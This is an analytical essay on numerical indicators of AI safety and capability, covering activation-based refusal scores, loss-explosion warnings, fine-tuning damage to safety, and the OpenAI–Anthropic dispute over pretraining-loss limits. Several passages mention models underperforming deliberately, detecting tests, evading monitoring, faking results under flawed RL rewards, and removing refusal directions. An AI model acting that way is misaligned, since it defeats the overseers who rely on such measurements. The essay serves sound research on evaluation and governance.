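Activations are closer to behaviour than weights are, because they show how a network processes a particular input. Researchers often study them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope each feature will match a concept people can recognise.

Sparse autoencoders are usually scored on how accurately they reconstruct the activations and how few features they need. SAEBench (2025), which compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, found that those that did better on these two scores did not reliably perform better in practice. The Matryoshka autoencoder, for example, did slightly worse on the two scores but was much better at separating concepts from one another. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the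 features will help find or remove a dangerous behaviour.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether a model recognises danger, using a score called SafetyAUC. They read the model's activations after the prompt but before the first word of the answer. They used an average Jacobian from each layer to the last to estimate which 100 words the model was most ready to produce, then counted how many were on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality. SafetyAUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect separation.

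The harmful prompts were 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The 320 harmless ones contained alarming words but had innocent aims, which makes it harder for a model to score well just by reacting to vocabulary. Separately, the StrongREJECT grader judged the models' actual answers to the harmful requests:

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
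| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 90.4% |

The abliterated model, from which someone had removed the internal direction that produces refusals, correctly had by far the lowest SafetyAUC. But SafetyAUC ordered only five of the ten pairs among the other five models correctly, which is no better than chance. Most of the errors are excusable because the top four scores are too close to tell apart. The exception is that SafeRL had a clearly higher SafetyAUC than Qwen3-1.7B but gave more harmful answers.

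The behavioural test may be partly to blame. SafeRL's developers rewarded it for offering safe alternatives and penalised unnecessary refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues report that it typically labels a request illegal and then suggests something else, which the grader may mistake for harmful help. This is plausible, but someone would have to read the answers to find out how many were harmless. If many were not, SafeRL identifies danger and helps anyway, and SafetyAUC can't detect that failure.

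They also tested each model at three levels of numerical precision, because developers often store weights less precisely to save memory. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. Storing them in 4 bits lowered a combined score, which also reflects words about willingness to comply, by 0.088 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.052 in Qwen3-4B and 0.044 in Qwen3-8B. A lower score is supposed to mean a less safe model, but the rate of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% in Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at 4.8% in Qwen3-4B and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B.

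These changes amount to five answers or fewer, so they don't show that the models became safer. Recognition may also weaken before behaviour does, as Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest, but their results don't yet show this happening. They sensibly propose no universal pass mark and state that passing is not a safety certification.

### Refusal alignment scores

*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem: people constantly publish modified versions of open-weight models, and testing how each one answers harmful requests takes time. The Refusal Alignment Score compares a modified model's activations with those of the official version.

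The method first averages the official model's activations on 11 harmful prompts and on 11 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction. It then measures how closely the modified model's activations point in that direction on harmful and jailbreak prompts. The drop from the official model, scaled using other variants whose behaviour is already known, is d, and the score is

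$$\text{RAS} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{5(d - 0.75)}}$$

Huang and colleagues tested the score on 18 variants not used for calibration, six each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They compared it with the share of harmful requests that each variant did not fulfil. The correlation was 0.934, the rank correlation was 0.851, and the score ordered 127 of the 153 pairs of variants correctly (83%). The score did much better than any generalisation measure in the first comparison, although the tasks are very different.

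The score is best at detecting large changes. One Llama variant in the calibration set, Lexi-Uncensored-V2, fulfilled 94% of harmful requests but scores about 68 by the formula, while another uncensored variant fulfilled 63% and scores about 35. Anyone who chose between them by RAS would pick the less safe one. A Gemma variant in the calibration set had lower refusal alignment than the official model but fulfilled only 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with the official model's 23.0%.

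Every official model has a d of 0, so it scores 97.7 however it behaves. The official Llama model fulfilled 10.6% of harmful requests, less than half Gemma's rate, but both models have the same score. RAS can therefore show that a variant has become worse than its official version, but not whether the official version was safe enough.

RAS saves computation, but how much depends on the number of variants. For five variants, it was between 3 and 80 times as fast as the behavioural test. For a single Llama variant, it took 545 seconds and the behavioural test took 572. These times leave out testing the calibration models' behaviour.

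### Warnings of failed training runs

A training run can cost millions of dollars and still fail because the loss suddenly explodes. Engineers usually watch for this by tracking the norms of weights and gradients. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking a distribution instead.

Every weight matrix has one input direction that it stretches most. Spectral Alignment is the cosine of the angle between this direction and an input to the layer, so it lies between −1 and 1. In a healthy layer, the cosine is positive for some inputs and negative for others. If it has the same sign for nearly all inputs, the layer responds to them in much the same way. Qiu and colleagues argue that training then keeps increasing the layer's spectral norm, which makes the activations grow until the run fails. Their derivation uses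 approximations and assumes a simpler network than a transformer.

They tested the idea on two training failures they caused on purpose. In the first, a 12-layer GPT-2 model was trained at low numerical precision, and its loss exploded around step 11,000. The average alignment had fallen from near 0 to below −0.2 by step 6,671, while the spectral norm did not look abnormal until about step 8,000. In the second, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained with too high a learning rate. Its alignment shifted by step 76, and its loss exploded around step 647. In matching runs that stayed healthy, the average alignment remained near 0.

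The norms were much harder to interpret. A spectral norm of 7.5 was normal in the first model, while one of about 2.5 preceded failure in the second. In the first model, the gradient norm fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the run approached failure.

The average alignment gave the warning in both cases, and it is a scalar, although Qiu and colleagues present this as evidence that distributions work better than scalars. The advantage of the average alignment seems to be that it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights and has a natural healthy value, 0, in both models.

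The evidence is still limited. Each experiment used the spectral norm to find the problem layer and then examined alignment there. During a live run, an engineer would have to monitor every layer without knowing which one mattered, and could get false alarms from the healthy ones. Two failed runs and two healthy ones are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

### A reassuring condition that does not last

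Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can make a model less safe even if the examples are harmless. This should be rare, according to a common geometric argument. If safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, an update for an unrelated task should be almost at right angles to all of them. In a space of a billion dimensions, a random update has on average only one ten-millionth of its squared length along any given 100 directions.

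Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this offers "false reassurance", because the right angle may exist only at the start. Suppose that a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and that safety depends only on b. Let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L(a, b) = -a - ab$$

At the start, the gradient points entirely along a, so a check for overlap with the safety direction gives 0. But once a has grown, the gradient also has a component along b. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to b², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

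Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. It holds if safety is concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, if the first update nearly avoids them, and if the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. They call the damage inevitable under these conditions, but measuring the bending in real models took too much computation, so their experiments don't show how often the third condition holds.

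They did test an Overlap Score, which multiplies the change in the weights by a Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes sensitivity to changes in the weights, whereas the earlier robustness score used changes in the input. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, and another AI rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how harmful the models' answers to 520 harmful requests were.

When all the weights were updated, the Overlap Score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. It did not clearly flag 100 examples chosen by a gradient-based method from an ordinary instruction dataset, although these raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. By comparison, 100 random examples from the same dataset raised it to only 1.76. Mathematics problems, which were classed as benign, raised the Qwen model's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

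With LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices, the Overlap Score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Fine-tuning the Llama model on mathematics with LoRA left its harmfulness at 1.10, so fine-tuning does not always make a model more harmful. Springer and colleagues describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance. It can be calculated before anyone has seen a harmful answer, but only after fine-tuning, because it uses the change in the weights.

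*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning concentrates curvature in late layers and disrupts the step that turns a model's internal representation of safety into a refusal. It does not destroy the representation itself. If this is right, a model could keep a high SafetyAUC while its refusals fail, so a developer would also need to measure that later step.

### What the better predictors have in common

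The more successful numbers reflect a known mechanism. Removing the refusal direction makes models comply, so RAS falls, as expected, when someone weakens that direction. The spectral bound shows that a theorem alone is not enough, because the theorem may explain little about the differences between the networks people actually train.

RAS also ranks models more accurately when they share an architecture. It ordered 40 of 45 pairs correctly (89%) when both models came from the same family, and 87 of 108 (81%) when they came from different families. The lower figure is still good, but it required a separate calibration for each family. A developer comparing two versions of one model can therefore rely on such a score more than a regulator comparing products from several companies can.

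Testing on unseen failures is the hardest condition to meet. Huang and colleagues rightly kept their 18 test models out of the calibration, but at least six of them are uncensored or abliterated, like several of the calibration models, so the kind of failure was often not new. Judging by their names, three of the six Gemma variants had been modified to remove refusals. A score that only separated those three from the others, and ordered the models within each group at random, would order 12 of the 15 pairs correctly on average. RAS also ordered 12 correctly. *Position* describes generalisation measures as fragile, which is a good reason to expect worse results on new kinds of failure.

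An internal number should also outperform a short behavioural test. If one model fulfils 90% of harmful requests and another 10%, sending each model ten such requests will tell them apart more than 99% of the time, without access to activations. Internal numbers would be much more valuable for models that behave well in tests but have a hidden fault. To test whether the numbers can detect such faults, one team could train some models to misbehave only after a secret phrase and mix them with ordinary ones. A second team, without knowing the phrase, would try to identify the altered models using a score and threshold fixed in advance.

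## Whether a number stays informative once it becomes a limit

A test on planted faults could show that a number is informative today, but not that it will stay informative once decisions depend on it. A developer who has to keep a number within a limit can change the model, or can change the number while leaving the model mostly unchanged, which is often easier. OpenAI and Anthropic argued about a limit of this kind in November and December 2026.

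Pretraining loss, the number in dispute, measures a model's capability, not its safety. It is relevant to risk because a more capable model can do more damage. But if a developer makes two copies of a pretrained model and trains one to refuse dangerous requests and the other to fulfil them, both have the same pretraining loss.

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, the loss over N tokens is

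$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, making it as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The loss also determines how far the model could compress the text, so researchers often describe pretraining as training a compressor.

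The loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give a certain word a probability of 12%, for a total loss of 2.1. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 1.05 and 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing losses per token without adjustment would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

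### Pachocki's proposal

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers.

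Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. If so, surprising new abilities will mostly arise as the loss falls, and the loss can serve as a benchmark for general intelligence even when nobody knows which abilities to test for. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, and models to get better at detecting when someone is testing them.

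There is a good case for using loss alongside safety tests. A safety benchmark covers only the hazards on its list, and a model that can distinguish the benchmark from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Loss can be measured without such a list, and the raw predictor has not yet had the training that would create most of its incentive to underperform deliberately.

Pachocki expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he has not asked anyone to adopt it as a limit, and OpenAI staff said that they were not yet making a specific proposal. It is also hard to say what danger a given limit would prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* found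 that loss falls steadily during pretraining while a model switches suddenly and repeatedly between shallow pattern-matching and real generalisation. Two snapshots of one model could therefore have nearly the same loss and generalise quite differently.

### How fast the loss is falling

Pachocki also published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards, although competitors could then see where the company stood. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed them two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

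The difference matters to anyone planning for a limit. A developer whose best model was 0.05 above the limit would need more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one.

The cause of the break is less clear. Cotra and colleagues discuss how to interpret it and what further data would help. All the losses come from one fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

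A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that METR should have considered this possibility. gw suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as a certainty.

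If gw is right, neither rate predicts the future well. A little over three years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year add up to a fall of about 0.19 in four years, or 0.047 a year. That average is about twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one, and at that rate a developer 0.05 above the limit would reach it in about 13 months. Published figures for 13 models from one company aren't enough to tell which rate will continue, so it would be unwise to set a limit whose value depends on the answer.

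### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". He shares Pachocki's broad aim, which he describes as avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors while nobody can check or stop it. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

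One drawback is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

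GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan presumably chose these models because they make his point well, but they are not exceptions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. So progress accelerated across the industry while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement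 learning.

Loss still tracks capability, which is part of what matters. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's data, points out three unreleased Anthropic models on the curves. The newest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Better reinforcement learning may account for some of that gain, but the result fits Pachocki's view that large falls in loss bring large gains in ability.

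Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his view that this would let them avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing. One crude way would be to make the model reserve 10% of its probability, at every step, for a token that never occurs. The probability of every real token would fall by a tenth, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. At METR's recent rate, that would hide eight months of progress, and the developer could undo it by deleting the unused token.

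An auditor with access to the model would catch this at once. It would be much harder to catch a developer who kept text resembling the test out of pretraining and taught the model the same skills later. (At least nobody would have a reason to train on the test text itself, the usual way to cheat on a benchmark, because that would lower the loss and bring the limit closer.)

People who want AI development to slow down disagree about how serious this objection is. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, says that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that it would be easy to sabotage performance on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. That seems right, since a developer can also lower a capability score, for example by testing the model with poor tools or too little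 time to reason, and a finished model may be able to underperform deliberately.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments (simulated tasks with automatic rewards) for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards a model for appearing to finish a task, the model may learn to fake its results. A limit could therefore make models considerably less trustworthy while only slightly reducing their capabilities.

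Kaplan would therefore track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company should wait for some time after training a new model before using frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI. Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and says there is still no solid science of alignment.

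Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan names some other measurements. The practical question is whether a model should have to meet every limit or only some combination of them. A combination would need weights, which raise the same problems as in composite safety scores.

### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

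Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress a limit on loss would still allow. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He computed each base model's perplexity on text published after all of the models had been trained, adjusting for differences in tokenisers. He then fitted a linear equation to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its log-perplexity and release date. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

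At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the rate of progress would have remained (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's decision to use only code.

Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models. He adds that halving it might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount. But the estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would move people and chips to the unrestricted stage, so progress would probably continue at more than half its earlier speed.

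OpenAI's own history suggests the same. In the 11 months between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, capability rose by 22 points at almost constant loss. The comparison with 6.9 points a year is very rough, because Anthropic's index may use a different scale from Epoch AI's and the invention of reasoning models may have been a one-off gain. It is still a reason not to rely on the lower figure.

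### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers more broadly to the idea that a measure becomes less informative once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

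Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form, can occur without bad intentions. If a score is partly noise, the model with the best score was probably also lucky, so its score probably overstates its real quality. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held over the normal range fails when someone pushes the measure far outside it. A relationship between loss and capability that held from 0.95 to 0.88 may not hold at 0.70. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative, like a person who warms a thermometer to heat a room. In adversarial Goodhart, people who know about the measure exploit the gap between it and the real target.

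Suppose that capability depends on the amounts x and y that a developer spends on pretraining and reinforcement learning:

$$C = 10\,(\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y})$$

Without a limit, the best plan is to split the budget equally. A regulator who looks at past models finds that capability rises reliably with pretraining and that every model with x = 25 had a capability of 100. The regulator therefore caps x at 25, expecting to hold capability at 100.

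| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 50, no limit | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Budget of 100, no limit | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| Budget of 100, limit of 25 | 25 | 75 | 137 |

A developer with a budget of 100 will choose the plan in the last row. The cap then reduces capability by 3%, instead of the 29% the regulator expected. Nobody cheated and the regulator's data were correct, but the pattern in those data existed because developers had no reason to split their budgets unequally. Spending on reinforcement learning also rises by half, so if Kaplan is right about its dangers, the cap could increase the total risk.

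The conclusion depends on the formula. If reinforcement learning could only bring out what pretraining had put in, capability might instead be four times the smaller of x and y. Past models with x = 25 would still have a capability of 100, but under the cap capability could not exceed 100, however much the developer spent on the other stage. This is a crux of the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan. Pachocki's description of other methods as harnessing the intelligence that comes from compression is closer to the second formula, while the gains from GPT-4o to o3 are closer to the first. Both could be partly right, if reinforcement learning can add a great deal for a few years before it has brought out everything pretraining put in.

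A minimum requirement for the spectral radius ρ would be even easier to defeat than a limit on loss. A rule might require a state space model to have a ρ of at least 0.95, to ensure it remembers its instructions. If a model's state has 16 coordinates that all halve with each token, its memory has a half-life of one token. The developer could add a seventeenth coordinate with an eigenvalue of 0.99 and connect it to nothing. This would raise ρ to 0.99, with a nominal half-life of 69 tokens, without changing the model's outputs. ρ could still be informative among models that nobody has altered in this way.

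### Training compute

Laws that single out the most powerful models have mostly relied on a different number, the count of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶, as a reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

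Under both laws, a developer may cross the threshold but must then assess risks, publish certain documents and report serious incidents. A misplaced threshold is therefore less serious than it would be under Pachocki's proposal, where crossing it too early would mean breaking a commitment to stop.

The number may be losing its value even for this modest purpose. On the day of Kaplan's article, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer. These include some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, says that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, most of that year's Claude models fall below California's line. backslashN is also alarmed by plans for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters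 of chips, since dangerous models might soon not need them. In reply, Vladimir Nesov noted that McCandlish's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest ones may well be above 10²⁶.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three, below even the European threshold. The law would then exempt new models as capable as those it was written to cover.

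Pretraining loss doesn't have this weakness, because more efficient pretraining lowers the loss. For this reason, one METR employee, speaking personally in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, though not necessarily the right basis. But compute, unlike loss, is something outsiders can estimate without access to the model, from the number of chips and the electricity they use, and a developer can't make it look smaller by changing the tokeniser.

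*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) anticipated the difficulty with both numbers. It argues that regulation becomes more diffuse and complex once progress no longer depends on larger pretraining runs alone, and recommends more transparency and oversight at technical bottlenecks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also notes this shift. Apart from GPT-4.5, it says, developers did little to scale up pretraining after GPT-4 and instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing models. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. This makes a company's total compute worth monitoring, even if the size of a single training run is no longer a good guide to what the model can do.

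### Value at risk

Banks have much longer experience with a limit on one number. Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is £10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks widely adopted VaR in the 1990s because it put shares, bonds and currencies on a common scale. Regulators used it to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses.

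VaR does not measure how bad the worst days are. Suppose two portfolios both lose £10 million on 1.5% of days and less than that on 97.5% of days. On the remaining 1% of days, the first loses £11 million and the second loses £500 million. Both have a VaR of £10 million, so a risk manager who looked only at VaR would treat them as equally risky.

A limit on VaR makes the second portfolio more attractive. A trader who sells insurance against a rare disaster collects a premium nearly every day, and if the disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each day, it may not affect VaR. The limit therefore gives traders a reason to move their risk into the part of the distribution that VaR doesn't cover, much as a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to move their effort into reinforcement learning.

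People can also change how they calculate the number. In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its VaR limit. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the unit's reported VaR by about half, and the traders kept enlarging their positions. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the unit lost at least $6.2 billion. The new model contained errors, and the bank later went back to the old one.

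After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall for calculating capital against trading losses. It did so mainly because VaR fails to capture the risk of extreme losses. The committee's version of expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. It is £10.4 million for the first portfolio above and £206 million for the second, so it separates them clearly. For losses that follow a bell curve, VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall is 2.34, so the change matters mostly for portfolios with unusually severe bad days.

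Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR. To test a 99% VaR, a bank counts the days on which it lost more than the stated amount, and there should be two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Checking an average over rare, extreme losses takes much more data, and a single huge loss can dominate the result. The Basel Committee therefore kept VaR for testing banks' models against actual losses. Regulators use expected shortfall because it covers the worst cases and VaR because people can verify it, and AI developers could sensibly combine two numbers in the same way. But expected shortfall still depends on a model of possible losses, and it will miss a disaster that the model leaves out.

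### When a limit on one number still helps

A limit on an imperfect number can still do some good, but the surrounding rules matter more than the choice of number.

The rules have to cover the main ways round the limit. A limit on pretraining loss needs at least one further limit, on capability after reinforcement learning, and developers would have to stay within both. o3 could not then have escaped scrutiny just because its base model was ordinary. The second limit can be useful without being precise, because it only has to make shifting effort from one stage to the other less attractive. The second limit would not stop developers from discovering better training methods while they wait. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions this as one of Anthropic's concerns, and Stein-Perlman warns that the accumulated discoveries could end a slowdown abruptly if someone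 stole them.

Faking the number also has to be harder than complying with the limit. An outside evaluator could measure the base model's loss directly, on text the evaluator chose after training ended, and could inspect the training data for suspicious gaps. At present, as oaoage explains, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves and not their levels. Anthropic does say in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute.

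A third condition is that nobody treats a model as safe because it is below the limit, even though exceeding the limit can be a good reason to stop and investigate. The European threshold meets this condition better than the Californian one, because the Commission can act on other evidence about a model below the threshold. JPMorgan's traders, by contrast, could keep enlarging their positions because the recalculated number was within its limit.

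The limit also needs regular revision. If capability at a fixed loss rises by 6.9 points a year, as in Ivanov's data, a limit meant to hold capability constant will be too lax within a year or two. Developers would have to agree in advance who may tighten the limit and on what evidence, because they will be reluctant to agree once a valuable model is close to it.

Finally, developers need a clear test for when to lift the limit. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors is a reasonable goal, but two companies could easily disagree about whether a new monitor qualifies, especially if one has a model waiting to be released. They could settle this by requiring the monitor to catch, say, 95% of planted cases of misbehaviour, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless cases, in a blind test run by people who work for neither company. Those figures would also become targets, so the evaluators would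 have to keep inventing new kinds of misbehaviour and keep them secret until the test.
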